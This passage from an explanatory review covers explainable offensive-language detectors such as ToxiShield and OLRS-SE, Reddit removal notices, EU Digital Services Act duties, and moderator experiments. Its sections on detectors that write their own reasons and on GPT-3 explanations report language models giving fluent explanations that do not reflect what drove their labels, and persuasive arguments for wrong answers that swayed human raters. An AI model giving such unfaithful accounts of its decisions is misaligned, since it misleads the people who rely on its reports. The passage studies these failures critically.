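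MUDES can also act as the detector. Ranasinghe and Zampieri tried a rule that treats a whole text as offensive if the model marks any span in it. On English tweets, the rule reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, close to the 0.92 of the best dedicated system. (Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.) Under this rule, the red words account for the flag, because the text would not be flagged without them. They still don't explain why the model treated "idiot" as offensive in a friendly sentence.

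*MUTED* (Tillmann, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach. It draws a heat map from the classifier's own attention, much as RECAST does, and needs no training on marked spans. For English, it also runs a grammar parser to separate the insult from its target. On data from the same competition, Muted reached an F1 of 0.51 with the team's own classifier, and between 0.15 and 0.23 with three versions of another, HateBERT. The comparison with MUDES is rough because the two teams used different parts of the data, but the gap isn't surprising, since a model trained to copy people's marks should produce more plausible highlights than a classifier whose attention wasn't trained for that purpose. Muted's highlights are more closely connected to the classifier's decision, though the same doubts about attention apply as with RECAST. Users can also move the highlighting threshold, which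 changes how many words are highlighted but not the classifier's decision.

### ToxiShield's three modules

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, propose changes in "pull requests", and other programmers review them in comments. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that checks these comments before reviewers post them. Its users write software for a living, but they are end users here because they did not build the detector.

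The first module, the filter, is a BERT model that classifies comments as toxic or non-toxic. The team trained and tested it on 38,761 review comments, of which 10,120 were toxic. It misclassified 59 of the 3,877 test comments (23 false positives and 36 false negatives), for an F1 of 0.97 on toxic comments. GPT-4o, which the team prompted but did not train, detected only 48% of the toxic comments.

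More of the filter's flags would be wrong in daily use, because about a quarter of the test comments were toxic and toxic comments are much rarer in real code review. If 1% of comments were toxic, the filter would, at the test's error rates, flag about 96 of the 100 toxic comments in every 10,000, along with about 80 acceptable ones, so 45% of its flags would be wrong. The team's definition of toxicity includes profanity, so it removed 1,359 comments containing profanity from the acceptable set. The test therefore doesn't measure how the filter treats friendly swearing.

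The second module, the "communication coach", names the kind of toxicity and explains it. It distinguishes 11 kinds, including insults, threats, entitlement and "object-directed toxicity" (abuse of the code rather than a person). The team had only 532 toxic comments with these labels, too few to train a large model, so it prompted existing models instead. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with a macro-F1 of 0.42. Its average F1 over all comments was much higher, at 0.75, because acceptable comments and profanity are common and easy to recognise.

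The third module, the "reframer", rewrites the comment. GPT-4o wrote polite versions of the 10,120 toxic comments, and the team trained a small Llama model on the pairs. Three automatic measures assess the result:

- Style transfer, 95.27%, is the fall in toxicity according to ToxiCR, an older detector for code review.
- Fluency, 97.03%, comes from a model that judges grammar.
- Content preservation, 67.07%, is the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts.

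The overall score is their harmonic mean, which a low value on any one measure pulls down:

J = 3 / (1/0.9527 + 1/0.9703 + 1/0.6707) = 0.84

Anindya and colleagues take the 67% to mean that the rewriter keeps about two-thirds of the original meaning, which seems too literal. Removing an insult changes a comment's meaning, so even an ideal rewrite would score below 100%, and GPT-4o's own rewrites scored only 74%. Two of the team rated 100 rewrites and gave them an average of 4.16 out of 5 for preserving context. The style score has the same weakness as RECAST, since readers may still find a comment offensive when a detector classifies it as non-toxic.

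### A correct flag with the wrong reason

The coach's errors matter because its answer is the explanation shown to the comment's author. Anindya and colleagues published a table of the correct and predicted labels for all 1,200 test comments. Of the 532 toxic comments, Claude recognised 464 as toxic but chose the right kind of toxicity for only 250. For the other 214, or 46% of those it recognised, the author would see a correct flag with the wrong reason. For example, it labelled 47 profane comments as abuse of the code. Some of these errors are harmless, since 143 comments had more than one correct label and a person picked one for the table. Newer models would probably do better.

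Some labels are also debatable. Annotators classified "Frigging love you Niki. Seriously" as flirtation, which counts as toxic here. Claude described the language as informal and affectionate and labelled the comment non-toxic, which looks more accurate.

The filter and the coach can contradict each other. Claude labelled 68 of the toxic comments as acceptable, so the filter could flag an author's comment and the coach could then label it acceptable. A tool could treat such a disagreement as a sign that the flag may be wrong, since Claude correctly labelled 605 of the 668 acceptable comments. That figure probably overstates how well this would work, because the acceptable comments that the filter wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average to classify.

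Even when the coach gives a correct reason, it doesn't explain how the filter reached its decision. The coach's instructions contain definitions, a list of profanities and a rule against labelling positive profanity as an insult. The filter has no such rules. If the developers retrained the filter to react to different words and it still flagged the same comment, the coach would receive the same comment and instructions. With the deterministic settings from the team's tests, it would write the same reason, so the reason can't show which words the filter reacted to.

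ToxiShield could check its explanations with little extra computation. If the coach's explanation cites a particular word, the extension could delete that word and run the comment through the filter again. If the comment were still flagged, the extension could warn the writer that the explanation is incomplete. Instead, two members of Anindya and colleagues' team reviewed the coach's answers to 100 comments. They found that 58 labels were correct, 17 gave the wrong type of toxicity, and 25 confused toxic and non-toxic comments. They also discussed examples of the explanations, but did not measure whether the explanations matched the filter's behaviour.

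### Ten developers for two weeks

The team recruited 10 professional developers in the United States and Bangladesh, showed them how to use the extension, and surveyed them after two weeks. Three had used it frequently, five occasionally and two rarely. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.3 for ease of use, 3.4 for making their tasks easier, 3.0 for saving time, and 3.5 for whether they would recommend it. Overall satisfaction averaged 7.83 out of 10. Ten whole-number ratings can't average 7.83, so some participants apparently skipped that question.

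The written answers are more informative. Participants complained that scanning was slow, and one objected to having to start it by hand. Another tried sarcastic and frustrated comments that the tool missed. A third argued that much of the toxicity in code review is behaviour, such as demanding needlessly large changes, which a detector of rude words won't find.

It isn't entirely clear which explanations the participants saw. The full paper describes an extension that runs entirely on the user's computer, with a filter and a rewriter that adds a short rationale. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, the team's two-page summary (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), puts all three modules in the extension. The full paper's description seems more likely, because Claude doesn't run on a user's own computer. If that description is right, the participants read a rationale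 about the rewrite but never saw the coach's reasons.

The trial found usability problems, but it can't show whether the developers became more polite, because it had no comparison group and the team kept no usage logs, to protect privacy. Without logs, nobody knows how many flags appeared, how many were correct, or how often anyone accepted a rewrite. The published ratings also don't cover whether the reasons were accurate.

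### What the makers saw in the errors

Anindya and colleagues learned much more from their own error analysis than a user could learn from the extension. They sorted the filter's 23 false positives by cause. The filter misread tone or context in 65% of them, such as a blunt technical complaint that something was "still just terrible". Another 26% came from jargon, such as "anal", a programmer's abbreviation for "analysis". The rest were jokes that commenters made at their own expense. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of bug reports, found that ".ass" and "nerd-font" caused similar false alarms. Hugging Face's *Model Card for toxishield* warns developers to expect such mistakes and recommends human review over automatic blocking.

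The team also examined the 78 rewritten comments, out of 2,018, that ToxiCR still scored as toxic. Only 20 were real failures to remove toxicity. Another 29 were flagged because of a name in the code, as in a comment that proposed calling a variable "is_disgusting_for". The rewriter had rightly left the name unchanged. Six contained a username that included a profane string, and the other 23 were plain ToxiCR errors.

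ToxiShield's filter might not repeat ToxiCR's mistake about "disgusting". If it did, a reviewer who typed that comment would see a warning, a suggested rewrite and a rationale. The reviewer would know that the comment was harmless, but not whether the filter had reacted to the variable name or to something else. A fluent rationale about keeping a constructive tone would hide the real problem, and a rewrite that replaced the name would make the comment useless.

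The makers can see 29 such cases together, so they have an obvious remedy to test. They could remove code names from comments before scoring them, then count how many false positives disappear and how many toxic comments the filter newly misses. A reviewer could not tell from the window that the mistake was common, or that this remedy might help.

### Rewriting for Stack Overflow

*Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) presents OLRS-SE, a system from October 2026 for sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. OLRS-SE keeps its explanation closer to its detector. It highlights offensive words, names the type and target of the offence, and offers up to three rewrites. Commenters may insist on their original wording, but the system then informs the moderators and may withhold the comment.

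The highlights come from LIME, run on 500 altered copies of the comment, and OLRS-SE keeps the five most influential words. For "you and your stupid java answer", "stupid" contributes 0.247 and "your" only 0.014. To choose words for replacement, the system rescales each contribution s:

scaled s = (s − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

Any word that scores above 0.5 is a candidate for replacement. The top word always scores 1, however small its original contribution. If a comment is condescending as a whole and no single word contributes much, the system will still flag one.

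LIME also explains only part of a severe flag. OLRS-SE treats a comment as severely offensive only if its BERT classifier flags it and a second check, which combines word patterns with Perspective API's score, agrees. The highlights describe the classifier alone. (The second check will need a replacement once Perspective closes.)

The rewriting mostly works word by word, as in RECAST, with a language model filling the gaps. "Do you have any stupid specific programming question?" becomes "Do you have any other specific programming question?", which is better. For a comment demanding that someone delete a post, the highest-scoring suggestion only replaces a strong swear word with "damn".

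Thirty students and computing professionals tried the system, and 98% of their answers about its helpfulness were favourable. They had watched a demonstration and then typed in offensive comments on request, so the figure reflects first impressions. It is also weak evidence about other sites. In GitHub comments, the classifier for severe offences found only 14% of such offences, so the people who wrote the rest would have received no severe-offence warning or explanation.

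### Detectors that write their own reasons

A large language model can label a comment and write the reason itself, whereas ToxiShield splits these tasks between a filter and a coach. Even so, the model's written reason can differ from whatever produced its label.

The training method in *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) relies on models arguing for whichever label they are given, which is a reason to distrust their arguments. For each training post, the researchers had a model write one explanation supporting the correct label and one supporting each incorrect label. They paired the first explanation with each of the others, so 100 posts with three possible labels give 200 pairs. Further training then teaches the model to prefer the explanation for the correct label. The method works well when labels are scarce. Using 6% of the training data for HateXplain, their Llama model reached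 a macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for a version trained on all of it.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the explanations in two ways. Fourteen crowdworkers compared explanations from two models for 342 posts, and clearly preferred Llama's only for acceptable posts, by 73 to 25. The models had been given the correct labels first, so they weren't explaining their own decisions. In the second test, GPT-4o-mini judged that the explanation agreed with the model's predicted label in more than 96% of cases. The first test measures appeal and the second measures coherence, but neither measures faithfulness, because a model could choose a label for one reason and write a coherent explanation that gives another.

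*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases part of its explanation on dictionary descriptions, which a reader can check. The system searches a text for words from a vocabulary of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek. When it finds one, a language model uses the term's dictionary description to determine whether the word is derogatory in context. For example, one Greek term can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also an insult for gay men. A second process, which doesn't use the vocabulary, searches for attacks on groups. The system flags a text if either process does.

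If the vocabulary process alone flags a text, the matched word is a real cause of the flag, because that process needs a match. When the model judges context, nothing guarantees that the reason it gives is the real cause. When both processes flag a text, another call to a language model merges the two reasons, which adds a step between the decision and what the user reads. Liartis and colleagues had people assess the system's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, and the system did better than language models working without the vocabulary. Those ratings are good evidence that the explanations appeal to people, but not that they reflect how the system made its decisions.

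Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, point out that the usual faithfulness tests fit written reasons poorly. Deleting a word is easy, but a reason such as "this relies on a stereotype" may not correspond to any particular word. They tested whether models stand by their reasons instead. A model first labels a text and lists its reasons. If the label is toxic, the researchers present each reason alone and ask whether it is sufficient. They score the answer as:

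reason sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model answers that the reason is sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it answers no. C is its confidence in that answer, and I measures how much new information any extra reasons add. A yes with C = 0.9 and no new information scores 0.9, while a no with C = 0.9 and I = 0.5 scores 0.045.

Across five datasets, three Llama models and a smaller Ministral model gave plausible reasons at first but became inconsistent under this questioning. The standard is arguably too strict, because "it contains an insult" and "it is aimed at a stranger" might justify a flag only together, and a model could reasonably reject either one alone. A model can also be consistent without being faithful, if it keeps giving a reason that played no part in its decision.

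*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a more direct test, which checks whether the concepts that most affect a model's answer are the ones its explanation mentions. On two question-answering datasets, it found plausible explanations that failed this check. The same method would suit offensive-language detectors. A tester could replace the praise in the football comment with a complaint, then separately replace "idiot" with "genius", and see which change alters the label. If only changing the insult alters the label, but the written reason discusses the praise at length, the reason is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible.

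## Removal notices on Reddit and under EU law

Most people whose posts a platform removes get either a short notice that names a rule or nothing. They never see highlighted words or a written analysis of their tone. Reddit users who receive a reason tend to have fewer posts removed later, but researchers haven't established that the reasons cause this. In the European Union, platforms must now give affected users a reason for each removal, and must also publish indicators of how often their automated tools are wrong.

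### Reasons for removal on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break local rules. Many moderators use AutoModerator, a program that can remove posts containing words they have listed. MIT Technology Review reports that a rule against a vulgar word also catches posts that discuss a politician's use of it, and users then have to ask the moderators to reinstate their posts. Moderators who explain a removal often do so in a public comment below the post.

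Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined these explanations in a sample of 32 million posts. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same texts, to see what the explanations were about. Many taught users the norms of the community. The team then used regressions to relate explanations to what users did next, including whether moderators removed another of their posts. A regression for a yes-or-no outcome usually has this form:

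log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × E + other measured factors

Here p is the probability of another removal, and E is 1 if the user received an explanation and 0 if not. A negative b means explanations are associated with lower odds of another removal. With a hypothetical b of −0.2, a user with a 50% chance of another removal without an explanation would have a 45% chance with one.

The odds were lower for users who had received explanations. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so bots could save moderators time. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect volunteers to take on the extra work of writing explanations.

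In a companion study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

A notice can give a reason without explaining what was wrong with the post. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion on the software company Discourse's forum about the Reddit study, one participant points out that Discourse's automated notices already give the type of complaint, such as "inappropriate". Another replies that the poster will want to know what was inappropriate about the post. A forum moderator in the discussion objects to public notices because people hate being shamed in front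 of a community. The Reddit findings therefore may not apply to private notices, or to forums where everyone knows each other.

### Whether the explanation made the difference

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert observed moderators' choices rather than assigning explanations at random. Moderators may explain a rule to a newcomer who made an honest mistake, but remove a spammer's tenth advert without explanation. The newcomer would probably have had fewer later removals than the spammer even without the explanation. Subreddits whose moderators write explanations may also have clearer rules. A regression can adjust for measured differences, such as a user's past removals, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a user's intentions.

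Even the effect of removal alone is hard to isolate, because someone who has just written an abusive comment may calm down the next day whether or not anyone deletes it. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, addressed this problem on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators there often delete a comment some time after it was written, and some users keep commenting in the meantime, so the team could separate the effect of the deletion from that of having written a bad comment. Deletion reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but they found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways. A similar comparison could test explanations, if moderators sent them at varying delays.

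Most later observational studies found that explanations were associated with better outcomes, though the benefits varied. The University of Florida describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits, where removal was associated with fewer later violations, especially when users received an explanation or guidelines. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied people who had merely commented in a discussion where a moderator explained a removal. They matched these bystanders with users who had behaved similarly over the previous six months but hadn't been in such a discussion. The bystanders went on to post and interact more, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve. The researchers had no viewing logs, so they had to assume that everyone who commented had seen the explanation.

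Randomised trials would be better evidence, but the largest recent ones did not test notices. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. For half of the users in the second trial, Nextdoor hid posts that scored at least 0.70 on Perspective API. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts but wrote about as many offensive posts and comments as the other half. The trial varied what people read, so it can't show how people react when a platform tells them it removed their post.

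Grüning and Katsaros also describe a Facebook study that is more relevant to the question. Facebook's software scored comments for rule-breaking and used the scores to decide which to hide and which to remove. People whose comments were removed received a notice and became less likely to post similar comments. Hiding comments had no significant effect. This suggests that people need to know about a sanction before they change their behaviour, but the removed comments also disappeared for everyone, so the study can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the removal.

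### Messages from bots and long messages

The largest recent study of Reddit notices covers 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared notices from three kinds of account: bots, moderators' personal accounts, and shared "modteam" accounts that don't reveal which moderator acted. They estimated the probability that each user responded in one of these ways:

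- Self-censorship, an unusually large drop in posting.
- Resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals.
- Compliance, which they calculated as (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance).

Users who received a notice from a bot scored 0.078 higher on compliance than those who received one from a modteam account, and 0.045 higher than those who received one from a personal account. They also censored themselves less. Zhou and colleagues plausibly suggest that people take an automated notice less personally. The difference could also arise because bots tend to act within seconds, when an author can still fix the post and try again, and because they probably handle the clearer cases. The advantage held within each category of violation, which only partly rules out these other explanations.

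The study's idea of compliance is also generous. It measures resistance with a curve that stays close to zero until further removals approach half of a user's activity:

resistance = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5)))

Here r is the number of further removals divided by the number of later posts plus further removals. A user with seven later posts and three further removals has an r of 0.3 and a resistance of only 0.02. The study would therefore class that user as almost certainly compliant unless they also posted much less. A user who learned to misspell an insult so that AutoModerator missed it would also count as compliant.

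The results on wording are more useful for designing notices. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, particularly after harmful or illegal posts, where the estimated effect was 0.90, compared with 0.19 for problems with an account. Messages that used cause-and-effect language were associated with less resistance. A short notice that gives a real reason would fit both findings. However, moderators may write longer messages to people they expect to argue, and Zhou and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causes. They also couldn't compare sending an explanation with sending nothing, because every user in their data had received some message.

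### Three duties in the Digital Services Act

In the EU, giving reasons is a legal duty. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online services, and its Article 17 covers removed posts, posts that a service makes less visible, and suspended accounts. The service must send the affected user a statement of reasons containing:

1. What the restriction is and, where relevant, where and for how long it applies.
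2. The facts and circumstances behind the decision.
3. Any use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the post.
4. The law or the platform's own rule that the post broke, and why it broke it.
5. How the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The Act gives no test for this, so platforms have a lot of room to decide how much detail is enough.

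Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave them entirely to software. If a detector misclassified a user's friendly joke, for example, the platform may not decide the complaint only by running the same detector again.

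Article 15 requires services to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must describe what the tools are for and what safeguards apply, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaint and reporting duties.

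The law thus separates the reasons given to the affected user from evidence about the detector. An Article 17 statement doesn't have to include an error rate, and an Article 15 report doesn't have to help users work out whether their own posts were removed by mistake. Neither article requires the platform to disclose the detector's score, the threshold or the words that raised the score.

An accuracy figure can also be nearly useless to someone whose post was removed. In the first section's example, the platform could report 94% accuracy because the detector was right about 940 of the 1,000 comments, even though one flag in three was wrong. A detector that flagged nothing would have been 90% accurate, because only 100 of the comments were offensive. A breakdown by language would help a little, but it could still hide a much higher error rate for a dialect or for jokes between friends.

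### A notice for the football comment

Suppose a platform in the EU automatically removes the comment "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal" because its detector scores it 0.86, above the removal threshold of 0.8. The commenter receives a notice that the comment broke the rule against harassment by insulting another person, that an automated system detected and removed it, and that the commenter can complain within six months.

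This is better than many real notices, because the football fan at least knows which rule the platform applied, that software made the decision, and where to complain. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, describes TikTok notices that mention only a "Community Guidelines violation" and offer an appeal button with no indication of what happens next.

But the notice, like the reasons from ToxiShield's coach, doesn't show which words triggered the detector. A platform could attach the same standard sentence to every removal under the harassment rule without anyone examining what the detector did.

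The author also doesn't learn that the score was close to the threshold, or how often the detector is wrong about friendly insults. The 65% error rate in the first section's example would give them a good reason to appeal. Without knowing it, they may assume that the platform forbids the word "idiot" and write more blandly next time.

Platforms have a reasonable argument for keeping scores and influential words private, since abusers could use them to find wording that just escapes removal. The argument is much weaker for the error rate on friendly insults, which would be very informative to honest authors but of little use to abusers. But a platform would have to measure this rate before publishing it, and it can report an ordinary accuracy indicator without doing so.

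If the author complains, a staff member may notice the word "brilliant" and restore the comment. The detector will still remove similar comments unless someone reports the mistake to its developers.

### What the public database contains

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). It doesn't include the moderated posts, so researchers can study the reasons but can't check whether they were right.

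Brandes read 25 statements from 25 platforms, chosen by a fixed random procedure. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the database has a field for this. On a stricter reading, 24 of the 25 failed to explain it. The exception concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions it didn't use, a reason the developer could act on. In another statement, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty".

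The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model graded them before Brandes checked the grades. The user's copy of a statement may also contain more than the public one. For example, it must explain how to challenge the decision, and the database has no field for that. Still, a rule-breaking item should be easy to describe in a sentence, and most of these platforms didn't describe it even in a field made for that purpose.

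Larger studies had similar results, according to Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. Platforms seldom fill in the optional fields for detail, their free text is often formulaic, and nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the required category. One group estimated that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law, though such statements can still name a specific rule.

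Ranucci and colleagues partly blame the form, which makes platforms choose one of 17 overlapping categories for each decision. For instance, the catch-all for "other" breaches of a platform's terms includes nudity and age restrictions, although protecting minors has its own category. The team also had GPT-4.1 match 447 policy documents to the categories, and it chose the catch-all for 21.4% of its assignments. This result is weak, since a human annotator agreed with only 30% of the model's specific assignments in a test sample, but the overlap in the official list is enough to support their point. Better categories still wouldn't fix the generic free text, where platforms can already write whatever they like.

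The database contains even less information about detectors. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, describes the database's two fields on automation, one with two possible values and the other with three. A researcher can count the removals that involved software, but can't learn which model a platform used, what score it gave, or whether the removal was a mistake.

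### Appeals and reversals

Appeals produce evidence of mistakes. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%.

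The platforms reported these figures themselves. The figures also cover much more than comments, with Google Search alone receiving 17.8 million complaints, so they don't measure how often detectors misjudge offensive language. They do show that about a third of complaints succeed, and since complaining is free, it is worth doing.

Users who lose can go to an independent dispute settlement body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings, Courthouse News reports. The centre explains that it decides many cases for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content, so nobody there judged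 whether the post broke a rule. The proportion of rulings for users is therefore weaker evidence of how often platforms are wrong than Courthouse News suggests.

People sometimes disagree about the rule itself. *Who Should Set the Standards?* had ten Arab annotators judge each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. In about 60% of their judgements, the post broke none of Facebook's standards. Users had supplied the posts, so these were probably removals they resented. Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputed moderation on Reddit, found that almost half of such cases involved automated decisions. A decision may therefore be reversed because a second reviewer interpreted the rule differently, even if neither reviewer made an obvious mistake.

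Even if every reversal were correct, the reversal rate would not be the error rate for all removals. Let a be the share of removals that users appeal, r the share of those that the platform reverses, and u the share of unappealed removals that are wrong. The error rate among all removals is:

w = a × r + (1 − a) × u

If users appeal 3% of removals and the platform reverses 39% of those, known mistakes make up 1.2% of all removals. The share of all removals that were wrong, w, is then 1.2% if every unappealed removal was correct and 98.2% if every one was wrong. It is surely nearer the lower figure, because people are more likely to appeal when they feel wronged, but a confusing notice could stop them from appealing a mistake.

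To estimate u, a platform would have to give reviewers a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. To find offensive posts that its detector missed, it would also need a sample of the posts it left up.

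## Experiments on people judging posts with explanations

Moderators who check flagged posts and staff who review appeals need to notice when the detector is wrong. In experiments, explanations of individual decisions have mostly failed to make people better at spotting mistakes, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision can make them worse. Some explanations save time, and many make people feel better informed. Tools that present arguments for both sides or point out what the first judgement missed have had more promising results.

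### Four outcomes

Suppose a moderator sees the comment "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal" with "idiot" highlighted. The highlight might help them decide faster, like the tool more, trust the detector more, or notice that this flag is a mistake. Researchers can measure speed by timing decisions, satisfaction with a survey, and trust with a survey or by counting how often people agree with the detector. Error detection takes more work to measure because researchers have to establish the right answers independently and include enough cases that the detector got wrong.

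These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A moderator who trusts the detector completely will be very fast and catch nothing, but a suspicious moderator isn't necessarily better. Suppose the detector is right in a share m of cases. If the moderator overrules a share w of its wrong decisions and a share r of its right ones, the final accuracy is:

accuracy = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)w

If a detector is right 90% of the time and a moderator overrules half of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct decisions, the moderator's final decisions are 86% accurate, which is worse than the detector alone. If an explanation made the moderator more sceptical of everything, so that both rates rose by ten percentage points, accuracy would fall to 78%, even though the moderator would catch more errors. A useful explanation has to make people doubt the detector's wrong decisions in particular.

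### Highlighted words and an unreliable detector

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports an experiment with 480 American workers from Mechanical Turk. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted how many people would call each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three-quarters, or more. The team had already asked 54 other workers about each comment, so every prediction had a right answer even though toxicity is a matter of opinion. Each correct prediction earned five cents.

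The highlights came from a detector made of two neural networks. The first selects words from the comment, and the second predicts toxicity from those words alone. The highlights are therefore more closely linked to the score than in RECAST, although the first network still uses the whole comment to select the words.

Carton and colleagues picked comments that the detector found difficult, so that participants would have plenty of mistakes to find. The detector chose the right quarter for only 37.5% of these comments, compared with 86% of ordinary comments from the same collection. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the detector was "not entirely reliable".

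| What participants saw | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Acceptable comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Comment and highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Comment and prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Comment, prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

Participants who saw the detector's prediction agreed with it 53.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for those who didn't see it. They were more accurate than the others when the prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights did not meaningfully change their agreement or accuracy. Highlighting only the most toxic passage did no better, nor did highlighting words from a fixed list regardless of context.

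The highlights changed which mistakes people made. Without a prediction, people who saw highlights missed more toxic comments but wrongly judged fewer acceptable ones toxic. With a prediction, the changes went in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the highlighted words and neglect the rest of the comment, where the detector may have overlooked something. Participants were fairly willing to disagree with a highlight but seldom questioned whether other words should have been highlighted too.

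The clear benefit of highlights was speed. People took longer to judge posts when they had to reconcile their own opinion with the detector's, but with highlights they were about as fast as people with no help.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a benefit of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The participants were untrained and read each comment without the surrounding conversation. But the conditions were favourable for showing that highlights expose errors, because the detector made far more mistakes than a real one would and participants had a financial incentive to catch them.

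Carton and colleagues convincingly explain the failure by arguing that the hard part of the task is predicting how other people will take a word, while a highlight only shows where the word is. A moderator can find "idiot" in the football comment without help, but needs to know whether the two people are friends.

### Reasons for the wrong answer

A written explanation can convey more than a highlight, so it can also mislead more. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and also why it was not. At least one of the two explanations for each tweet therefore supported the wrong answer. The team recruited 2,400 Americans online and had three people rate each combination of tweet and explanation for hatefulness on a scale from 1 to 5.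 A separate group rated the tweets without explanations.

These are the average hatefulness ratings when GPT-3 received a direct request for reasons:

| Label from the original annotators | No explanation | Reason for "hateful" | Reason for "not hateful" | Both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

Explanations supporting the wrong answer moved people's ratings about 0.4 or 0.5 points towards it. In one tweet, the writer suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Without an explanation, the three ratings were 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's explanation was that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology, which is a bizarre reading. Two of the three people who saw this explanation rated the tweet 4. It presumably influenced them, even though the three gave it only 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

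People's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations were correct. For tweets that weren't hateful, people rated incorrect explanations as more persuasive than correct ones (3.37 versus 3.03) and more logically sound. Wang and colleagues point out that many of these tweets contained slurs or swearing, which made it easier to argue that they were hateful.

The study's main result is that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. I would put less weight on this figure than on the averages, because a judgement counted as wrong whenever the majority of three raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority of three others who saw none. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets. Two groups of three would surely have disagreed about some of those anyway, and the study had no second group without explanations to show how many.

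Showing both reasons together returned the averages almost exactly to their levels without any explanation. Individual tweets still changed label fairly often when the two reasons were short. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides worked better, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them never scrolled down to read the whole text. Excluding those 69 improved the results further, perhaps because reading both sides helps, or because people who scroll are more careful in general.

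Newer work suggests that attentive readers may be able to recognise a bad explanation. For the dictionary-based system described earlier, Liartis and colleagues found that annotators rated the content of explanations lower when the text had been misclassified, though the writing remained fluent. These explanations also tended to include extra details, some of them irrelevant, to justify the decision. But the annotators' job was to assess the explanations, and a moderator with hundreds of posts to clear may read them less critically.

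### Snapchat's moderators

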